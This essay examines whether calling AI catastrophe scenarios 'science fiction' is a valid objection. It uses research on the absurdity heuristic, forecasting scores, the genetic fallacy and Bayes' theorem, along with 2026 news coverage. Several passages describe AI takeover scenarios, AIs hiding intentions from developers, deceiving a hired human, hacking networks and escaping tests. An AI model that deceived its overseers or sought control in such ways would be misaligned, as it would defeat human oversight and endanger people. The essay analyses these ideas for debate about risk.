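# The Science-Fiction Objection to AI Catastrophe Stories

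## What people mean when they call an AI catastrophe story science fiction

The science-fiction objection is the claim that one can dismiss an AI catastrophe scenario because it resembles science fiction. People raise it against warnings that AI could kill enormous numbers of people or take control away from humanity. Many cite *The Terminator* (1984), and Skynet, the machine antagonist of the film series, has become a common shorthand for AI catastrophe.

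The objection came up constantly in September 2026. The Hindustan Times article *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years.

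Journalists then asked how AI would cause a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press story about the scenarios behind such warnings, cites Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, who said that the doomsday arguments do not hold water. He called them "sci-fi", said they entice "a certain childish style of thinking", and added that the leading AI companies find them useful for recruiting. The story also reports that Coxon had conceded on X that he needs to get better at explaining how the end would happen, and that he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

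Coxon's difficulty is real. When pressed for specifics, he suggested a newly synthesised virus, or a hacking spree that takes down critical infrastructure. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* quoted that answer as part of its complaint that the case for doom is vague. But if he had answered at length, with a date, a sequence of moves and a last day, his answer would have been much closer to a screenplay, and critics would probably have made Guerrero-Saade's charge instead of calling it vague.

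### The vocabulary of the dispute

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm ranging from the scale of a major war or pandemic up to human extinction. Much of what the term covers does not involve rebellious machines. The Associated Press story includes nuclear war and engineered pathogens among its scenarios, and it drew on work by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, who imagined humans planning and carrying out the biological attack.

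Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. The system does not have to be malicious. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to produce as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper clip factories, and humans die because they are in the way.

A takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how AI systems could take control from humans. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* recounts one ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligent AI (one more capable than humans) kills humanity with a bioweapon. Takeover scenarios attract the science-fiction objection more than other warnings do because they are stories, with plots in which machines act.

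### Three claims under one label

"That's science fiction" can mean that the scenario is improbable, that people got their belief in it from films, or that the belief is embarrassing to hold. Speakers switch between these claims, sometimes within a sentence. Guerrero-Saade, for example, said that the arguments fail and also made an unflattering remark about the people they attract. The claims need to be separated because evidence for one may not support another.

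Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the improbability claim bluntly. In an interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and described the future that AI's critics fear as "science fiction". He was claiming that this future will not happen. He also applied "complete nonsense" to the forecast that AI will destroy half of American jobs, which does not resemble the plot of a killer-robot film, so by "science fiction" he may have meant little more than "false".

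Other writers mean something narrower by the phrase. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* applied it to the percentages that AI researchers attach to human extinction, arguing that they are guesses expressed as numbers. This objection concerns how little is known about the risk, which might be tiny or large, and the same article warned against discounting the fears completely. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* grouped science fiction with spreadsheets and "political imaginaries" as frictionless environments, where a technology spreads without meeting real-world obstacles. The professor's commentary for CNA made a similar point, arguing that an AI that wanted to cover the planet in paper clip factories would need planning permission and would then face lawsuits.

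A simple way to tell these cases apart is to remove the comparison with fiction and see how much argument is left. Strictly speaking, only the part that disappears is the science-fiction objection. The Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) is full of such comparisons. It links today's fears to the Terminator movies and calls Anthropic's own warning of existential risk, in a leaked share prospectus, a "science-fictional claim". Yet its case doesn't depend on them. It argues that people had switched off safeguards, or left systems unattended, before the year's AI hacking incidents. It also cites Michael Vermeer of RAND, who regards extinction forecasts as prophecies based on untestable assumptions, and a RAND study in which nuclear, biological and climate-altering routes to extinction all needed human action. Without the comparison, Huang's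 remarks are mostly assertion, along with the advice that governments should not restrict a technology over scenarios that have not materialised.

The claim of borrowed belief appears in a sentence of Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026), which suggested that where a person stands on AI risk may depend on how deeply they internalised *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. This offers a reason why someone holds the view but leaves open whether the view is true. Huang has hinted at the same explanation. TechSpot quoted him complaining of a "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world and remarking that many people grew up enjoying the genre. His main complaint there, that the narrative damages industry, society and governments, is a separate point, since a true warning can also be bad for business.

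Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a more careful version of the borrowing claim. According to its summary line, tales of AI acquiring a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models". Its writer, Amanda Gefter, examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which GPT-4 hires a human through an online marketplace and lies to him about being a robot. She uses transcripts of the original test to argue that Harari's version was badly misleading. The suspicion that people are telling themselves a familiar tale was useful here because it led Gefter to check the records.

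In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball applies the borrowing claim to AI companies instead, which he says have exploited a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines to set the terms of debate. He thinks the real answer to the doomsayers concerns how the subject is presented and has little to do with probabilities. Someone who was sure that the probability of catastrophe was high would find that answer odd.

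Finally, calling a story science fiction can make it embarrassing to agree with. Guerrero-Saade's word "childish" is a plain example, since it implies that an adult who takes the scenario seriously has poor taste in ideas. Critics can ridicule a text in the same way. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* described *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as part "third-rate sci-fi".

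Coxon believes that concern for their reputations changes how people talk about AI catastrophe. In his resignation post he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while admitting their fear in private. He is a party to the dispute and outsiders cannot check what he heard, so this is only testimony. Yudkowsky made a related remark before his book came out, saying that humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist (Reed Albergotti, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, 2025). Neither man was talking about films in particular. People also dislike sounding alarmist about bank runs and bad wiring, so these two remarks are not enough to show that science-fiction films cause the reluctance.

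### From feeling fictional to doing nothing

The worry for someone who wants to warn the public is that people will believe a story less if it feels fictional, and that if they believe it less, it will move them less and they will give it less attention, money or political support. This chain sounds so natural that it is easy to accept all of it after seeing evidence for only one part.

The first link is from the feeling to the belief. Hardly anyone who hears a takeover scenario has the time or training to work through it, so most listeners rely on a heuristic, a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer without a full review of the evidence. One such heuristic might be "This sounds like a film, so it is probably made up." Such shortcuts often work well enough, but when one produces errors that consistently lean in one direction, psychologists call the result a bias.

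But a story's resemblance to science fiction doesn't always make people doubt it, and can even make them believe it more. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (2026), the radio host Scott Detrow said that he could hardly believe how much James Cameron's old films now feel like real-life warnings. For him the resemblance made the news more pressing. The borrowing claim, that people fear AI because they watched *The Terminator*, depends on something like Detrow's reaction, because it assumes that fiction raises belief rather than lowering it. Both effects could occur, in different people or in the same person at different times, but a critic who relies on both should explain when each applies.

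The second link, from belief to action, can also fail. Coxon anticipated the most common retort to his post, which is to ask why AI researchers keep building something they think might kill everyone. He answered that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes and feel locked in a race, believing that nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, they believe the scenario about as firmly as anyone does and still work on the technology. Conversely, even a modest probability is enough to move someone who thinks the outcome terrible enough. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reported that Senator Sanders granted that critics might turn out to be right about AI developing safely, but still wanted a ban on superintelligent systems.

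Sometimes an article takes some of these steps without the others. In the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), Steven Greenhut wrote that a British report on real incidents of AI systems slipping out of control reads like a scene from *Terminator* just before Skynet becomes self-aware. He did not use the comparison to deny the incidents. He opposed new regulation partly because he thinks legislators who struggle to reform a motor vehicle department's computer system have no hope of controlling machines that baffle their own makers. Someone who knew only that he had mentioned *Terminator* and opposed regulation would have wrongly assumed that he dismissed the incidents as science fiction.

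Embarrassment can keep a person quiet about a scenario at work even if they find it entirely credible. Others can't distinguish this silence from disbelief, but it would need a different remedy, because better arguments do little for someone who is already convinced and is worried about looking foolish.

A story can also frighten people even when it is fiction and feels like fiction. Detrow told NPR's listeners that the scene in *Terminator 2* in which a nuclear blast destroys Los Angeles has always scared him, though he also said he does not think AI is anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos. Horror films likewise frighten people who know the events are invented. So an alarmed audience may not be persuaded, and a warning that sounds like Hollywood could become less credible without becoming less frightening.

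Anecdotes like these can show that a link can fail, but not how often, and asking people will not settle that either. If a poll found that people who call a scenario film-like also think it unlikely, the resemblance might have caused their doubt, or they might have already doubted the scenario and called it film-like to dismiss it.

A survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign respondents to groups, show each group a different version of a text, and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, such as age, politics and how much science fiction they have seen. In a framing experiment, the versions have the same content and differ only in presentation. For example, one might mention *The Terminator* and another might not. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the presentation caused the difference.

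The questions researchers ask determine what such an experiment can show about the chain. "How much did this seem like fiction?", "How likely is it?" and "Would you support a law against it?" address three different steps, and "How worried are you?" measures fear.

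## The absurdity heuristic and when it misleads

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike anything familiar. "This sounds like a film, so it is probably made up" is one example. When people say "that's a film" about a robot uprising, they mean that they know such events only from fiction. Nobody has lived through one or read about one in an old newspaper.

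In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asked what goes on in people's minds when they answer a claim, particularly a forecast of future technology, with "Absurd!" He suggested that they are using the inverse of the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut psychologists already knew well.

### Judging by resemblance

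Someone who uses the representativeness heuristic judges how probable a thing is by how closely it resembles what they expect. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes the standard demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The students had ranked the statements by how much they sounded like Linda, but the first cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

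People make this error even when money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most (65%) chose a sequence that was another option on the list with a green added at the front. The longer sequence was closer to the die's mix of colors, but it was less likely to come up because it contained the shorter one.

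In Linda's case, people also ranked "bank teller" on its own as improbable because it seemed unlike her. An outcome likewise seems less probable the less it resembles what a situation usually produces. Yudkowsky's examples were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking.

The absurdity heuristic usually works. Very few objects fall upward, and a person who worked through the physics before doubting each report of one that did would have little time for anything else.

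Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly to an absurdity when a plan depends on it or when it seems like cheating. For example, a man who says he saw a little blue man walking down the street just seems odd, but if he says the little blue man will bring you a pot of gold in return for your wallet, you become suspicious of him as well as of the story. Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support this, but it would fit how critics of AI warnings often turn from the scenario to the motives of whoever is telling it, as Guerrero-Saade did with his remark about recruiting.

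### Three circumstances in which the heuristic becomes a bias

The absurdity heuristic becomes absurdity bias when people use it where it is unreliable or where they have a better method. Yudkowsky names three such circumstances.

The absurdity heuristic can mislead people even when they know the underlying laws. A rising helium balloon seems absurd if all you know is that things fall. Someone who knows why most things fall can calculate how fast the balloon should rise, and that calculation ought to override the surface impression completely. Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to trust the calculation until they see the balloon rise.

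His historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling stock in the Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years, and his accusers called these "absurd and deliberately misleading statements". De Forest was right about the technology. It is less clear that his accusers ignored a calculation they had in front of them, as they would have to for the case to match the balloon example. They may simply have had no way to tell his company from the many bad ones, and an investor in 1913 who turned down every stock that promised a marvel would probably have avoided many bad investments.

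The absurdity heuristic also misleads when people have abstract information, such as statistics, that should count for more than their impression of absurdity. Yudkowsky's example is studies showing that marginal spending on medicine has no net effect. Marginal spending is the last bit added on top of the rest, so the finding is compatible with medicine saving many lives. But it breaks the surface rule that medicine cures, and people may reject it for that reason alone. A reader who rejects the studies because of a flaw in their method is not showing absurdity bias, even if the reader turns out to be wrong.

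Finally, the absurdity heuristic misleads when a process is changing too much for its past appearance to be a guide. Yudkowsky wrote that the future is usually "absurd" because its surface rules do not hold steady over fifty-year intervals. A person in 1900 who judged forecasts for 1950 by how closely they resembled daily life would have been applying a sound heuristic to a case it doesn't fit.

None of this means that anything is possible. Yudkowsky added that no event of the twentieth century, however absurd it would have seemed in the nineteenth, broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law only by counting mass as energy. The correction is fair, but Yudkowsky's point mostly holds, because the law survived with an amendment while everyday expectations about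 travel, work and communication proved wrong.

### Is "absurd" worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky then made the much stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy". Maximum entropy is a term from information theory for the most noncommittal probabilities possible, which for a yes-or-no question are 50% each way. So he was claiming that people who dismissed ideas as absurd would have done better to say they didn't know.

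A commenter on the essay doubted this. The commenter wrote that the heuristic looks terrible when judged by things that seemed absurd a century ago and then happened, but that these are "a highly self-selected sample". A fair test would include every prediction people made in 1900, including the absurd-sounding ones that came to nothing, which hardly anyone remembers.

The commenter also recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had come true or nearly so. The list is weak evidence about claims that struck people as absurd, because whoever drew it up presumably thought the predictions were likely. If they did sound absurd at the time, a success rate of one half would support Yudkowsky.

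A scoring rule can show how often absurd-sounding claims would have to come true for him to be right. The logarithmic score penalises forecasters according to the probability *p* they gave to what actually happened. The penalty is log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is the number of times one has to halve 1 to reach *p*. A forecaster who says 50% is penalised 1 bit whether the claim turns out true or false. Suppose "absurd" means a probability of 1%. If the claim turns out false, the forecaster had given 99% to the truth, and the penalty is only 0.0145 bits. If it turns out true, the penalty is 6.644 bits.

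Suppose one of ten absurd-sounding claims comes true. A forecaster who called them all absurd, giving each a 1% chance, gets a total penalty of 9 × 0.0145 + 6.644, or about 6.77 bits. A forecaster who said "I don't know" each time, giving each a 50% chance, gets a larger penalty of 10 bits.

Let *f* be the share of absurd-sounding claims that come true. The average penalty for saying 1% is 6.644*f* + 0.0145(1 − *f*) bits. This equals 1 bit, the penalty for saying 50%, when *f* = 0.9855 / 6.6295, or about 0.149. So saying 1% scores worse than saying 50% only if more than about 15% of these claims come true. Saying 0.01% raises the penalty for being wrong to 13.29 bits and lowers the break-even point to about 7.5%.

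| Probability given to each claim | Penalty if the claim is false (bits) | Penalty if it is true (bits) | Total for ten claims, one true (bits) | Does worse than "50%" if the share that come true exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 10 | – |
| 10% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 4.69 | 27% |
| 1% | 0.014 | 6.64 | 6.77 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 13.29 | 7.5% |

Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds only if many absurd-sounding predictions came true, and neither he nor his critics counted them. His claim is very probably false if it covers absurd-sounding claims of every kind, including perpetual motion machines and predictions that the world would end on a particular date. It could still be true of a narrower group, such as forecasts about a technology by people who understood it.

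Beating "I don't know" is also a low bar, because a forecaster who calls these claims absurd still does worse than one who knows how often they come true. Another commenter compared giving each claim a 1% chance with giving it 10%, in a world where one such claim in ten comes true. The 1% forecaster gives the true claim a tenth of the probability that the 10% forecaster does, and loses far more accuracy on it than they gain on the nine that fail. Over ten claims, the table shows a total loss of 6.77 bits for the 1% forecaster and 4.69 for the 10% forecaster, where lower is better.

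Complete ignorance justifies a probability of 50% only when there are two possibilities. A detailed takeover scenario, with named companies and a sequence of moves, is one of an enormous number of detailed futures. Someone who knew nothing would have to divide their belief among all of them and would give this one very little.

Nobody knows *f* for a one-off claim. AI systems will either take control from humans or they won't, and there are no earlier similar cases to count. Someone who groups the scenario with failed prophecies of doom will put *f* near zero, while someone who groups it with warnings from a technology's own developers might put it well above 7.5%, and we cannot use the score to decide which grouping is right.

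Forecasters gain little from extreme confidence. Lowering the probability of a claim from 1% to 0.01% improves a forecaster's logarithmic score by about 0.014 bits if the claim is false and worsens it by 6.64 bits if the claim is true. The change improves the average score only if fewer than about one in 460 such claims come true. A feeling that something is silly is too coarse to distinguish one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. But that difference matters a great deal when the claim is about everyone dying, because few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

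The commenter who had complained about selection later distinguished two meanings of "absurd", and the distinction seems right. The word can mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is tiny. Lack of surface plausibility is some evidence against a claim, so it is not a mistake to lower one's estimate because of it. But the commenter concluded that, for a forecast about the distant future, lack of surface plausibility alone can never justify assigning a tiny probability.

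### Where to stop asking for reasons

The essayist Scott Alexander took up the problem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022), after a reader complained about one of his posts. Alexander had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper about as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, mainly by arguing that it was absurd. But he also believed in things that many people find absurd, including AI risk, and the reader wanted to know why he trusted his sense of absurdity in one case and not in the other.

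Alexander's defence was that every argument rests on an appeal to absurdity somewhere. If he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would have been assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check this by studying construction costs in Saudi Arabia, but he would then be assuming that the Saudis had not secretly developed some amazing construction technology. He could go on like this forever. Anyone who wants to reach a conclusion has to leave some assumptions unquestioned, although it is closed-minded to question none.

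He thought a writer could sensibly stop at the first level of argument the audience accepts. Hardly anyone thought Neom was a good idea, so he could point to it without arguing further. That isn't enough when there are people on both sides. As a young man he read a pseudoscientific book on extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals, but the sceptics he found laughed at the idea and never addressed the book's studies. By this standard, "that's science fiction" is fine among friends who already agree, but a poor reply to someone like Hubinger, who works on these systems and takes the danger seriously.

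A person thinking alone has no audience to set the level. Alexander found Yudkowsky's three circumstances true but of limited use here, because they cover cases where somebody hands you clear facts "on a silver platter". He instead offered parts of what he called "a mediocre answer". One part is to make predictions and keep score. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing claims too early. (In the scoring example, such a forecaster would average a penalty of about 2.2 bits per claim, more than twice the penalty for always answering 50%.) You can also look again when someone you trust asks you to, and occasionally check something you are sure of. If everybody did this, someone would happen to catch the claims that had been wrongly dismissed as absurd.

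Alexander's remaining suggestion was to ask why the claim came up at all. If you pick a number between one and a million for no reason, you can immediately dismiss the idea that it will win a draw. Neom deserved a moment's scrutiny because a government was prepared to spend $500 billion on it, and Alexander felt he had to explain why it would do that for something obviously absurd. His explanation was that the king was a megalomaniac and people were afraid to disagree with him. He admitted that this was close to Bulverism, the practice of explaining why opponents hold a belief instead of showing that it is false, which he hates.

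Some of the people who warn of AI catastrophe build AI themselves, so anyone who dismisses the claim as absurd needs to explain why they would make it. Critics have suggested that they want recruits or publicity, or that they were influenced by watching *The Terminator* as children, but such explanations are just as easy to come up with for true beliefs.

### What ease of imagining is evidence for

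A scenario may seem absurd partly because it is hard to picture. In *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, the post to which Yudkowsky was responding, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine. The writer Will Wilkinson had mocked the columnist Ross Douthat for calling a certain political future "easy to imagine", writing that it is just as easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the Great War.

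One of his readers replied that failing to imagine something is "argument by failed search". If I look for my keys for ten seconds and don't find them, I have learned very little about whether they are in the house. Likewise, the strength of "I can't imagine how an AI could kill everyone" as evidence depends on the effort and knowledge that went into imagining it. The same reader warned that succeeding in imagining something is no more reliable than the sources we draw on, since a scenario may be easy to picture because of a vivid film. This is the worry about generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating events in an invented story as data about the world.

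Psychologists have studied the general effect as availability, the ease with which examples come to mind. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky explains that more English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the reverse because words beginning with R are easier to recall. He also cites work on flood plain residents, who seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. He concludes that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

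*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985), directly tested how the difficulty of imagining an event affects how likely it seems. The researchers told students about a disease supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Some students in each group only read the description, and the rest also had to imagine having the disease. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

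That last result suggests that asking people to picture something they can't picture may be worse than not asking, which is a problem for anyone who wants to warn them about AI. But two later experiments make it risky to rely on that result. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, randomly assigned 277 people, many of them psychology students in Bergen, to four groups. One group vividly imagined sitting in a restaurant on holiday abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire. A second imagined that this could have happened in the past, a third thought about terrorism in general terms, and a fourth did no exercise. All four groups judged the risk of terror attacks abroad about equally. The study was designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one.

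In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) found that imagining terrorism did not raise the risk people perceived. They wondered whether terrorism was already too vivid for the exercise to add anything, so they tried again with climate change. In the pilot study, tourists who found the consequences of events such as floods easier to imagine also thought those events riskier, with a correlation of 0.45. In the main experiment, people imagined specific episodes of flooding and extreme temperature, but this did not raise the risk they perceived either, even for flooding, which was supposed to be harder to imagine. So people may picture floods more readily because they already take them seriously.

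These studies differ from Sherman's in ways that might explain the results. His students knew only what the researchers had told them about the disease, whereas everyone has heard of terrorism and floods. Bø and Wolff also measured perceived risk, which includes how bad an event would be as well as how probable it is. An AI takeover is closer to the unknown disease in that nobody has experienced one, but most people already have images of it in their heads.

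*Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people judge a new risk by using past experiences to simulate it, and that the simulation works better the more similar those experiences are to the new event. The researchers surveyed 4,525 Americans about COVID in 2020. Respondents who had been in hospital for something else in the previous year estimated that 11.8% of infected people would die, against 7.9% among other respondents. Scientific estimates at the time were about 0.68%. People over 69 put their own risk at 3.6% on average, while those aged 18 to 30 put theirs at 8%, although the disease was far more dangerous to the old. The researchers suggest that older people had survived many other troubles, and that these memories interfered with imagining death from COVID.

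Survey patterns like these have other possible explanations, so the team also ran an experiment on cyberattacks, prompting some respondents to recall particular experiences. As the theory predicted, the prompt raised risk estimates more when the experience was more similar to a cyberattack. If the theory is right, two people who know equally much about AI can disagree about how absurd a takeover scenario is because it brings different memories to mind.

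### Which parts of a takeover scenario are still absurd

When Yudkowsky listed absurd events in 2007, he put machines thinking next to water flowing upward. Philosophers may dispute whether machines think, but a machine that discusses a tax return in fluent English no longer seems absurd. It is also now news instead of fantasy when an AI system breaks into a computer network or acts outside the limits its operators set. Critics of AI warnings accept that such incidents happen and argue about who was responsible.

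Other premises are still strange, because nothing in ordinary experience resembles them. Takeover scenarios usually require an AI that is better than people at almost everything that matters, including strategy and politics. The AI must hide its intentions from the people who built it, sometimes for months, and governments and armies must fail to stop it. In the worst versions, such as the bioweapon ending of *AI 2027*, everyone dies.

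The balloon case doesn't help much with AI catastrophe scenarios. Physics gives a definite answer about the balloon, but no theory of AI lets anyone calculate that a system of a certain size will seize power. Physical law still limits an AI, which needs electricity and hardware like any other machine, but the scenarios generally don't break those limits.

Abstract information matters more. Someone who ignores test results or a report on real incidents because the scenario sounds like Skynet is making the error that Yudkowsky described with the medical studies. But the evidence covers only some of the steps in a catastrophe story. After an AI escapes from a test, a person can fully accept that AIs can do this and still find it hard to believe that one could defeat an army.

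Yudkowsky was writing about the instability of the future over fifty-year intervals, but many current scenarios are set within five or ten years. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade. Most of the world's surface rules hold over such a short time, since the roads, courts and power stations of 2030 will mostly be those of today. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked which aspects of reality stay stable, and for how long, which is a better question than whether "the future" is absurd. What software can do has changed within a few years, so a sense of absurdity formed in 2015 is a bad guide to it. Factories, laboratories and government departments change much more slowly. A reader therefore has better reason to find it absurd that an AI would cover the planet with paper clip factories by 2030 than that an AI would deceive its developers.

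## Whether resemblance to a film is evidence against a scenario

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, gave almost the whole science-fiction objection in a September 2026 podcast interview with Yascha Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that comes up mainly because the entertainment industry has bombarded everybody with it for years. He wouldn't rule it out, but he put it on a par with aliens landing tomorrow.

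Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The scenario resembles a film.
2. People invent films for drama.
3. So people who believe the scenario got it from films.
4. So the scenario is probably false.

It is true enough that takeover scenarios resemble films and that screenwriters are not forecasters. The trouble starts with the word "so".

### From resemblance to falsehood

A belief can resemble a film without coming from one. Screenwriters borrow ideas from scientists, and people who reached a view in some other way may still use a film to explain it. The cryptographer Matthew Green asked whether AI safety had nothing to offer beyond worries about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, answered that very few technologies in history have threatened to end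 the world, so experts and the public both use fictional examples. If he is right, a film reference in a warning is mostly evidence of what the speaker expected the audience to recognise.

Even if the belief did come from films, that wouldn't make it false. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. The standard example, which *The Genetic Fallacy* repeats, is the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream and was right about it.

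Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that a bad origin is evidence that a belief is false only if the source is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. A magic eight-ball is unreliable, but it answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, so learning that someone consulted one is no evidence that they are wrong.

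The broad claim that AI systems could take control from humans doesn't become less likely because a screenwriter has used it. A critic might reply that nearly every film set in the future gets the future wrong. That is true if we count the whole plot, but added detail makes a plot less likely whoever writes it, just as Linda is less likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

### When the origin of a belief does matter

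A better version of the argument follows a general form that the philosopher Guy Kahane describes in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The critic first shows that some process explains why a person holds a belief, then shows that the process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't respond to the truth, and concludes that the belief is unjustified. Kahane's example is a doting mother who thinks everything her son does is admirable and would think so even if he had done the opposite, so her praise isn't evidence about him.

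The objection succeeds against someone who fears an AI takeover if they would find it just as plausible even if it were impossible. This is true of a person whose only reason is that *The Terminator* frightened them at the age of ten.

The objection is much harder to use against people who give other reasons. For Kahane, an off-track process, meaning one that doesn't track the truth, discredits a belief only if it leaves no room for anything that does. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that doesn't discredit relativity. Likewise, an AI researcher may have entered the field because of a film and later become worried because of test results. A critic can still say that the fear came first and the researcher went looking for reasons to justify it, which does happen, but then the critic has to examine those reasons.

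A belief's origin also matters less when there is strong independent evidence for the belief. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry considers the argument that smoking bans are suspect because the Nazis had one. It fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Nobody has evidence that strong for an AI takeover, so suspicions about the belief's origin deserve more weight here than they do with smoking.

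Debunking arguments also apply in both directions, as Kahane points out. Someone who has thought of killer machines as entertainment since childhood might dismiss the danger whether or not it was real. Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a person has no good grounds for a belief, and the belief may still be true.

A historical version of the argument uses past predictions instead of films. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists ways people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, including nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation, and observes that civilisation is still here. The article grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs a separate evaluation. Even so, the record is better evidence than a resemblance to *The Terminator*, because it consists of real predictions. But it would look much the same if several of those dangers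 had been real and people had avoided them through care or luck. It also could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

### How far a film should move a probability

Bayes' theorem can show how much the existence of a film about a hazard should change our estimate that the hazard is real. The change depends on how likely the film would be if the hazard were real, compared with how likely it would be if the hazard were not. Film-makers like frightening subjects, whether real or not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95% of real hazards and 90% of unreal ones have films about them, and that we give some hazard a 10% chance of being real before we consider films. Learning that there is a film about it would raise that chance to about 10.5%.

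Imagine 1,000 such hazards. A hundred are real, and 95 of those have films. The other 900 are unreal, and 810 of those have films. That makes 905 hazards with films, of which 95 are real:

95 / (95 + 810) ≈ 10.5%

Learning that the film exists raises the probability only slightly, from 10% to about 10.5%, and the critic needs it to fall. Learning that a hazard has no film would be more informative. Of the 95 hazards without a film, 5 are real, so the probability would fall to about 5.3%.

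A hazard's appearance in a film should lower the probability that it is real from 10% to 1% only if unreal hazards are 11 times as likely as real ones to appear in films. If 90% of unreal hazards appeared in films, only about 8% of real ones could. That is very unlikely, given all the films about nuclear war, epidemics and asteroids.

The same arithmetic applies to debunking arguments. Suppose an AI researcher issues a warning, and we think such a warning is three times as likely if the danger is real. Our estimate rises from 10% to 25%. Then we learn that the researcher grew up on *The Terminator* and so would have issued the warning either way. The warning is no longer evidence, and our estimate returns to 10%. It shouldn't fall below that, because we have lost a reason to believe in the danger but haven't gained a reason to disbelieve in it.

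Mounk mentioned a suggestion that AI systems could learn from the science fiction in their training data that machines are supposed to behave in certain ways, such as plotting to take over the world. If so, the films would be a small part of the cause, and a critic could hardly cite them as a reason to worry less.

### Generalising from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky reports that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, the first response mentions *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He explains what is wrong with this response in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences.

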